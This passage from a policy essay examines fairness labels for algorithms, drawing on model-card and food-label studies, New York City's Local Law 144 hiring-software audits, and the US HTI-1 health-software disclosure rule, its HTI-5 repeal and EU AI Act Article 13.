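The 95% interval for the rise in the second batch is wide, from 10.6% to 47.5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because Thanksgiving, on 24 November 2022, fell within the three weeks after each batch. It should also have affected the comparison models. The mixed result probably means the effect is small, varies between models or depends on a few models in the second batch.

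Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that users prefer fairer models. The new cards, which averaged about 600 words, described the models in general, and people may have downloaded a model because its card explained how to run it. A label that revealed a large gap between groups could reduce downloads. Results by group also seem to have been rare on the site. Only 15% of existing cards had an evaluation section, and the results in those sections were mostly averages for a whole test set.

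Of these studies, the Hugging Face experiment comes closest to a field trial, because it recorded what real users did. But it measured downloads, which are free, and people can download a model without using it. None of the studies followed hospitals, banks or employers as they bought models with and without fairness labels, or checked what happened to the people affected.

Such a trial would need many buyers. Suppose 40% of buyers would choose the more even-handed of two products without a label and 55% would with one, a shift about as large as the effect of a correct warning in Gaba and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would need about 170 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level. Few markets for medical or lending models have 340 organisations making the same purchase at about the same time. It would be easier to start with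 a website that hosts thousands of models, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies of model cards.

### What food labels have changed

Supporters of fairness labels can cite decades of research on food labels in real markets, but fairness labels have no comparable record of their own. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* combines 60 studies found in a 2014 search. With labels, consumers took in 6.6% fewer calories and ate 13.5% more vegetables. Manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64% and the sodium by 9%, although these estimates rest on only three and four studies, respectively. A trade-press account of the research, FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019), adds that labelling had no significant effect on the calories or saturated fat in products.

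The largest change therefore came from manufacturers, but it involved only one ingredient. This fits Frohlich's view that the Nutrition Facts panel had its greatest effect by changing recipes. It also suggests that publishing a figure doesn't guarantee that producers will improve it. A vendor might quickly fix a gap between groups caused by a badly chosen cut-off, but leave one that would take years of new data collection to fix.

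The design of a food label also affects what people choose. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a review of research up to May 2021, found that traffic-light labels multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and that warnings about particular nutrients multiplied them by 3.6. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these figures imply that 60% would choose it with traffic lights and 78% with warnings. Like the wording above Gaba and colleagues' bar charts, these labels influence people by stating a plain judgement, but it is easier to judge correctly whether a food is high in sugar than whether a model is fair.

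Large shifts in what people choose can also produce smaller changes in what they eat. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a 2025 modelling study of England, drew on a review of this kind. It assumed that people would buy 6.5% less energy from packaged food with traffic-light labels and 12.9% less with warning labels. For lack of evidence, it also assumed that the effect on shoppers would stay the same over time. That assumption may not hold for fairness labels, because a purchasing committee might read them less closely after seeing many of them.

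Chile requires warnings on foods high in calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat, and both shoppers and manufacturers have responded. Greenthal and Sorscher cite studies in which purchases of drinks that qualified for a warning fell by 24% after the law took effect, and the number of products high in any of these fell by 7%. Both studies compared the country before and after the law, which also covers advertising, so the labels may not account for all of the change. Evidence about manufacturers also comes from relatively few countries. Of the 39 articles in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 review, 21 were about Australia and New Zealand.

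#### Who bears the harm

A decision maker who ignores a fairness label passes much of the harm to someone else, whereas a shopper who ignores a nutrition panel usually eats the food or feeds it to their family. For example, a lender that turns away a good borrower loses some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. A lender that thinks only of its own losses will focus more on defaults than on the good borrowers it rejects.

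Shoppers' responses to food labels may therefore overstate how strongly buyers will respond to fairness labels. The difference may be small. Gaba and colleagues' participants chose the fair model slightly more often for a client than for themselves, though they gave up nothing by being fair. Lawsuits, bad publicity and professional duties can also give a hospital or employer reasons to care about other people's losses. Where those pressures are weak, the label's effect will depend mostly on how much the buyer cares about the people affected.

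#### Whether the reader has an alternative

A shopper who dislikes what is on a nutrition label can usually buy something else, but Greenthal and Sorscher argue that information helps people less when cost, availability, stress or lack of time limits their choices. In Chile, consumption of sugary drinks fell by 29% in households with more education and 22% in those with less. Limited choice could explain the difference, but so could the less educated households' higher initial consumption, since the fall in millilitres was about the same for both groups.

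A small clinic may be in a similar position if only one model works with its records system. Even if it understood the label, it would have no other model to choose, while a large hospital could choose among several vendors. Price could widen this difference. Logos that mark healthier foods in the Netherlands and Denmark were associated with higher prices, and vendors might likewise charge more for models that perform well for every group.

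Buyers of models have some options that food shoppers lack. A hospital can change a model's cut-off or restrict it to patients for whom it works well, whereas a shopper can't change how much sugar is in a biscuit. A big hospital network can also require better results for a group in its contract, which gives it far more influence over a vendor than one shopper has over a food company. The people the model assesses have much less choice. By the time someone applies for a loan, the lender has already picked the model, and the applicant may never see the label.

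## New York City's published audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race and the employer has posted a summary online. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The posted summary is meant to show job applicants how the software treats people like them. It is close to a compulsory fairness label, since every employer must report the same measures for the same groups, although the law prescribes no layout.

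### What employers must publish

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Employers and employment agencies, not the software's vendors, must publish the audit results. This requirement applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law may therefore not apply to an employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight.

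The audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the software. It covers men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 intersectional groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity. These categories come from a form that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and they do not include age or disability.

The calculation depends on what the software does:

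- If it selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate.
- If it gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its rate by the highest group's rate, and does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

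The employer must publish the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group. It must also state the audit date, where the data came from, when it began using the software, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why. The employer must still publish that group's number of applicants and rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

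A percentage threshold is a poor guide to which figures are reliable. One of DCWP's sample audits covers only 168 people, so it must include an impact ratio for a group of four, which is above 2% of the total. An audit of a million applicants could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000, which is below 2%.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that the scoring rate can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences away from the median score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 16 men and 4 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

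The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Reading the city's sample table

DCWP's other sample audit is for software that screens résumés, with data from several employers. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
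|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

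A Black man thinking of applying would learn that 42% of Black men got through, compared with 52% of white men. He wouldn't learn whether the software rejected qualified people, because the audit has no error rates. He also wouldn't learn how Black men fare at this particular employer, or whether they would do better if a person read the résumés. The employer must tell him how to request another selection process if one is available, but doesn't have to provide one, so in practice he can apply or look elsewhere.

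An employer would probably look for ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The only one in the sample is the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. It is among the least reliable figures because the group has only 17 women, and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group is small enough that the auditor could omit its ratio. The employer might ignore the 0.84 for Black applicants because it is above 0.8, even though a gap this large between Black and white applicants would occur less than 1% of the time if selection had nothing to do with race.

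The sample also contains a mistake. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants as a whole, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The combined row has 13 more applicants than the rows for men and women together, but 32 more selections, so applicants whose sex was unknown can't explain the difference. Adding up the men and women gives an impact ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.97. The numbers are illustrative, but DCWP published them as a model for auditors after two rounds of public comment, and the mistake hides a gap about as large as the one for Black applicants.

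### How many employers publish

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers might. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers.

| | Employers checked | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
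|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers published both an audit and a notice. The other 380 may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, emailed notices to applicants, or put the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. Employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the software's score.

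Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may be right, since the law's definition is narrow. But nobody outside a company can check its claim, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it.

Even published audits were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for one, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits really were. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

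### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and job. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although employers that keep using the software need a new audit every year.

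Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' collection involved race or intersectional groups, so a label with rows only for sex would have missed them.

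#### Missing demographic data

In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and a few audits had more people with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases for each group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the software had selected either all of them or none. DCWP's sample has 250 unknown applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640 (27%) or as high as 420/640 (66%). If the white selection rate stays the same, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of the published 0.84.

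Across the real audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the sample, this second assumption would add about 38 people to the 390 Black applicants, and the impact ratio could range from 0.77 to 0.94.

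An auditor could narrow these ranges with little extra work by reporting how many of the applicants whose group is unknown were selected by the software. The employer should have this number, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

#### Pooled and invented data

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided it has contributed its own data or has never used the software. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them interview 50 of each, while the tenth interviews 50 men and 20 women. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.94, and all ten employers can publish it, including the one whose own ratio is 0.4.

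Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for software from the vendor HireVue, seemed to share some underlying results.

An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports did. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Readers can learn almost nothing from such figures about how the software treats real applicants.

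#### Inconsistent calculations and verdicts

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was higher than 1, although the definition doesn't allow this. Most of these came from one auditor, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. For two tools, one of which detects plagiarism, the figures had the opposite of their usual meaning because being selected was bad for the applicant. Most audits (62%) didn't identify the job.

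Some auditors and vendors added verdicts that the law does not require. One audit based entirely on test data rated every result green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

The collection is good evidence of what employers publish, but it doesn't reliably show how biased hiring software is in New York, because the employers that publish may be unusual and their figures leave out many applicants.

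### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it called the city's system "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits under the law.)

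The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in published audits, but it does not cover employers that published none.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find those employers, and received only two about hiring software in the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026). So few complaints are weak evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant who has never seen a notice may not know that software assessed them. People who did try to complain may also have failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

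DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it refused to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations.

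DCWP has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in January 2026. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine gave a speech emphasising the enforcement of existing laws shortly before he appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, which The Chief covered in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The previous leadership refused to look for violations without complaints. Unless Levine reverses that, a tougher agency could still direct most of its effort at employers that have published something.

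### The incentive to publish nothing

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, but one that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. They argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. Their example, an age discrimination case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum fine. But employers also have to consider how likely each cost is, and the risk of a fine has been low.

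An employer with bad figures can respond in several ways without making its hiring fairer:

- It can stop using the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.
- It can give the score less weight, or say that it does, and decide that the law no longer applies.
- It can pay for an audit and keep the results private. Several auditors said in interviews for a related study that clients had done this.

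Employers with good figures, on the other hand, may publish them to improve their reputation, even if the law doesn't apply to them. A small difference in how many employers publish can make the public record look much better than reality. Suppose 200 employers use covered software, and half have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 30 employers with good figures publish them and only three with bad figures do, 91% of the public audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

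There is some direct evidence of this. Auditors interviewed for the related study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. One employer removed an audit with low ratios in two demographic areas, though it may simply have stopped using the software. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues could measure the effect, because nobody has a list of the unpublished audits.

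The legal risk of publishing may also be changing. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the EEOC, describes the Trump administration's attack on disparate-impact law, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Weaker federal enforcement would give employers less reason to hide a low ratio or to fix it.

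### Objections and proposed changes

Employers objected to the burden of the rules before they took effect. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and needed software to handle them. It argued that giving applicants ten business days' notice would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter objected that people who skim a résumé for ten seconds are biased too, and nobody audits them. This is a good argument for publishing results for human decisions as well, as Wright and colleagues recommend. Without those results, applicants can't tell whether avoiding the software would help them.

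Auditors have mostly objected that the required figures are too narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes an audit that also checks how an organisation governs its software and assesses the risks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rule doesn't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. If recruiters often overrule the software, the two kinds of audit could give very different results.

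City and state politicians have proposed more oversight. Hoodline reports that a City Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI office with its own complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), the union DC 37 supports a state bill that would regulate AI tools used in hiring and promotion and require human oversight.

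Researchers' proposals deal more directly with missing audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using the software, and the city to keep all audits, including old ones, in one public collection with a standard format. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The two changes would work best together, because employers that had declared themselves exempt would be missing from the register unless the law also covered more software, and without the register the city would still have to search hundreds of websites.

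Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This would make the ratio a pass-or-fail test, despite the problems of small groups and missing data, and under the present rules it would give employers with low ratios another reason to publish nothing. They also raise the idea of a safe harbour protecting employers from liability for what they disclose. Employers would then probably publish more unfavourable figures, but rejected applicants could be prevented from using those figures in court.

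## Required model information in US health software and under the EU AI Act

A federal rule on health software required developers to provide 31 items of information about their predictive tools. Unlike New York's hiring law, which prescribes the groups and measures that an audit must cover, it let developers decide how to measure fairness and for which groups. The federal requirement took effect in January 2025 and ends on 28 December 2026, after a dispute largely about who was supposed to read the information.

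### What the US rule required

The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs federal certification of electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors used certified software, according to a 2022 federal report cited in a California Department of Justice (2026) letter opposing the rule's repeal.

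HTI-1 covered tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to support decisions, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of readmission. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for developers, sets out the 31 items, which the rule calls source attributes. They include who developed the tool, who paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, and how the developer tested it. Eleven of them bear on fairness:

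| Source attribute | Type | Could the developer mark it unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and social variables the tool uses | Description | No |
| How well the training data represent demographic groups | Description | No |
| Approach to making the output fair | Description | No |
| Approaches to managing or reducing bias | Description | No |
| Fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | Result | No |
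| How, and how often, the developer monitors fairness | Description | No |
| Outside data or setting used to assess validity and fairness | Description | Yes |
| How well the outside data represent demographic groups | Description | Yes |
| Fairness in data from a different source | Result | Yes |
| Fairness in local data | Result | Yes |
| How often the developer corrects problems with validity or fairness | Description | Yes |

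Only one of the three results was compulsory, and it was the least useful to most hospitals. A model trained and tested on patients from one large teaching hospital could look fair there but serve a rural hospital's patients unevenly. The developer could mark the results that would reveal this as unavailable, though the software had to show that they were missing, so a purchaser could ask why.

The compulsory result was listed under "quantitative measures of performance", so developers presumably had to give a number. But the regulation did not specify a measure or any groups for that result, or require a separate figure for each group. The summary of the final rule in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) refers only to giving users "information on whether" a tool had been tested for fairness.

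This let developers choose which measure of fairness to report. Suppose a sepsis model ranks patients by risk equally well within groups A and B, but its scores for group B are all half a standard deviation lower. Its AUC is the same for both groups because AUC depends only on the ranking within each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off that catches 80% of sepsis cases in group A catches only 63% in group B. A developer could have reported equal AUCs under the fairness heading without telling hospitals that the alert missed more than a third of sepsis cases in group B.

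HTI-1 did not prescribe a layout either. Several commenters on the draft wanted a standard format, partly so that clinicians who move between hospitals would not have to learn each one's system. ONC declined, saying that experts had not agreed on a format, and invited industry, universities and patient groups to develop one. ONC had drawn the attributes from 17 sets of reporting guidelines, including Mitchell and colleagues' model cards and the clinical Model Facts label. HTI-1 lists the contents of a label but does not set a fixed format that would let a hospital compare two products line by line.

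The duty to supply the contents also applied only to tools that the software developer supplied as part of its own product. A developer that supplied no such tools had to provide the 31 fields but could leave them empty, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). A hospital that added another company's model could therefore have 31 empty fields, which its staff could fill in if that company provided the information.

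### The agency's case for repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would drop the source attributes. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still drops the source attributes, and it ends a duty on developers to analyse and reduce their tools' risks, including risks to fairness.

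Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, gives the agency's reasons, which amount to three premises:

1. Clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients.
2. The burden of compliance discouraged investment.
3. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule are the right places to deal with the safety of algorithms.

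The first premise supports repeal only if the information is of little use when clinicians don't read it. Most of the argument over HTI-5 has been about whether that is true.

### Whether anyone read the information

The agency wrote in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice quotes, that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with source attributes. It added that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.

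The point about clinicians is plausible. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert during a night shift is not going to read 31 fields, and the FairAware study found that people understood fairness measures poorly even after a tutorial. The point about evidence is much weaker. HTI-1 did not require anyone to count or report views, so hospitals and software companies would hold any records. The proposal also appeared less than a year after the requirement began. AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, asked the agency what literature review or evaluation method it had used, but neither AMIA nor California offered viewing figures either.

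Critics mainly reply that clinicians were never the principal readers. AMIA wrote that transparency is generally meant to support a health system's own evaluation of AI, "rather than point-of-care decision-making by individual clinicians". According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some said the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams decide whether to approve a tool, what to demand from its vendor and when to switch it off.

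If they are right, we should expect few views. In a hospital with 1,000 clinicians and ten predictive tools, a committee of five that read the information on each tool once a year would generate 50 views a year, or one for every 20 clinicians. That number would look like failure if the aim was to inform clinicians, even though the committee had reviewed every tool.

Some evidence suggests that people do read this information. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance handbook for academic medical centres, requires source attributes when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. AMIA says health systems request and review model cards from current and prospective vendors.

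There is better evidence that hospitals need the information. In 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how health-care providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many of the hospitals questioned relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and said that vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this made the results more or less biased. The inquiry began before HTI-1, so it doesn't show that source attributes solved these problems.

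Surveys of what people want are less persuasive. The California Department of Justice cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. All the respondents belonged to the coalition, which promotes responsible AI, and they could call transparency important without committing to anything. In an American Medical Association survey cited by AMIA, 72% of doctors said performance metrics and validation data would be useful, but that doesn't show how many would look at them.

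Doctors may still benefit from information they never open. AMIA reports that its physician members would be more likely to distrust a tool's advice if they couldn't see how its developer had trained it. That reaction could be sensible if they believe that colleagues or outside experts are checking the information, but if nobody is, its availability falsely reassures them.

None of this evidence shows a hospital rejecting, restricting or improving a tool because of its source attributes. AMIA accepts that there is too little evidence to judge whether the requirement worked, and concludes that the agency should have waited. This is reasonable because a hospital may go several years between purchases of the same kind of tool.

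Even if the first premise is true, it supports a narrower change than the one the agency made. ONC could have stopped promoting the information to clinicians and kept the duty to give it to hospitals. HTI-1 required access only for "a limited set of identified users", which could have been a committee. ONC itself encouraged bedside use in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which urged clinicians to ask their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

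### What compliance cost

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an official estimate that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. The estimate covers all 14 criteria that the rule removes and the seven it revises, so it doesn't show what source attributes cost or whether they were worth the money.

Developers had to comply with HTI-1 by the end of 2024, so they have already spent some of the money, and repeal won't recover it. In Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, the trade association for record-software companies complained that the rule left too little time to develop, test and install the necessary upgrades. AMIA argues that most of the remaining cost is for maintaining the tools, which developers should be doing anyway.

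The agency's case is stronger for new companies, which would still have had to build everything from scratch. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, predicts that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give health-care providers more choice. Existing developers also complained, rightly, that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI tools without disclosing anything. ONC doesn't regulate those companies, so it could remove this inequality by itself only by demanding less of the developers it certifies.

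Repeal also moves some of the work to hospitals. Suppose a vendor needs 200 hours to document a tool properly, and 300 hospitals use it. If each hospital instead spends five hours requesting and chasing the same information, they spend 1,500 hours in total, and the vendor has to answer 300 different questionnaires. The total work falls only if most hospitals don't ask, and those hospitals save time but know less about the tools they buy.

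### What other regulators cover

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools built into health records do not count as medical devices, and AMIA says recent FDA guidance has further narrowed the agency's oversight.

Some harmful models would not ordinarily be called devices. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. The algorithm led staff to double-book poorer and marginalised patients more often. Double-booked patients who turn up may have to wait or get a rushed appointment. A hospital would need to know each group's false positive rate, where "positive" means a predicted no-show.

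The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies more widely. It requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. This duty falls on the hospital or clinic, not on the vendor, which knows what is in the model. One of the source attributes listed the demographic variables a tool used, and in 2024 ONC had promoted source attributes partly as a way for clinicians to comply with the rule. The repeal therefore makes the rule harder to follow, and the third premise relies on that rule.

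Checking a model's inputs isn't enough. A hospital could find no race variable in a tool like the one discussed earlier, which predicted spending instead of need, and wrongly conclude that the tool was safe.

The first of the three premises is plausible but concerns the wrong reader, the second lacks a separate cost estimate, and the third overstates what other regulators do. The best argument for repeal, which the agency made only in part, is that the attributes were so loosely specified that a developer could comply without telling a hospital much about fairness. But that is a reason to specify groups and measures. California likewise urged the agency to revise the requirement instead of abandoning it.

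### What hospitals can still ask for

After 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will mostly have to get it through its purchase contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a contract term and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital could improve on the old list by asking for each group's true positive rate and predictive value at the cut-off it plans to use, with the number of patients behind each figure. It could start from Duke's Model Facts template and add rows for demographic groups.

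Contracts work best for large buyers, since a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. AMIA also warns that developers could sell features that certification used to require as optional extras, at prices smaller providers can't afford. The hospitals least able to test a model themselves may therefore also be the least able to get the vendor's results.

A shared voluntary format could help small buyers. The Coalition for Health AI has a model card that it calls a nutrition label, and the California Department of Justice says the coalition introduced it in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente. If enough large buyers insist on the same card, vendors will have it ready for small ones too. But a vendor whose model performs poorly for some groups can decline to fill in a voluntary card, much as employers in New York can avoid publishing an unflattering audit.

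The health sector has asked the government for more help with AI governance and with evaluating tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. HHS, ONC's parent department, described the responses to its earlier request for information on AI in June 2026, four months before the final rule.

FDA labelling rules still apply to tools that count as medical devices. They do not replace a general requirement, because the appointment model and many similar tools have no device label.

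### The EU's instructions for use

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is clearer about who the information is for. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that are concise, correct and comprehensible to deployers, the organisations and professionals that use the systems. High-risk systems include hiring and credit-scoring software, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

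The instructions required by the EU AI Act must state the system's accuracy, the measures used to assess it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. This requirement is closer to a fairness label than HTI-1's because it covers performance by group instead of "fairness" in general. The Act also applies well beyond health care.

However, Article 13 leaves out most of what would make the results comparable. It doesn't specify which groups to report, which measure to use for them or how to lay out the results. The phrase "when appropriate" also weakens the requirement, because the provider makes the first judgement about whether group results are appropriate. A vendor might argue that it has too few patients from a group to report anything, which is sometimes true but can also be an excuse. HTI-1 handled missing results better,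 because it required a developer that had no results from outside data to say so.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for hiring and credit systems and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so a purchaser needs to check which date applies before relying on Article 13. It will take longer to learn how vendors interpret "when appropriate".

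### Whom to write the label for

HTI-1 was meant for too many kinds of reader. ONC wrote in 2024 that transparency would help clinicians, patients, health systems and software developers trust predictive tools, and would inform decisions to use, update or retire them. Clinicians rarely make those decisions alone. The source attributes mostly covered what a purchaser would want to know, but the agency promoted them to clinicians and then cited clinicians' lack of interest as a reason to abolish them.

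The EU Act avoids part of this problem by addressing the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, whereas nobody had a comparable duty to read the source attributes in US health software.

Both regimes suggest writing a fairness label for the people who choose and oversee a model, because they have time to compare products, can consult a statistician and have the power to demand changes. They can also take from the label the little that clinicians need, perhaps a single line beside an alert. Patients may want to know whether a hospital used a model and whether anyone checked how it performs for people like them, so they need a separate, simpler notice.

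This approach suits large hospitals better than small practices, where the clinician may also be the person who buys and oversees the model. Either the label would have to be clear to that person without help from a committee or a statistician, or a larger organisation would have to review models for the practice.

How a regulator should judge whether a label works also depends on who the label is for. If it is meant for committees, the regulator would do better to ask hospitals whether someone reviewed the results by group before each new tool went live, and whether the review led them to reject the tool, restrict it or change its cut-off. Counting clinicians' clicks would be the wrong test for such a label.
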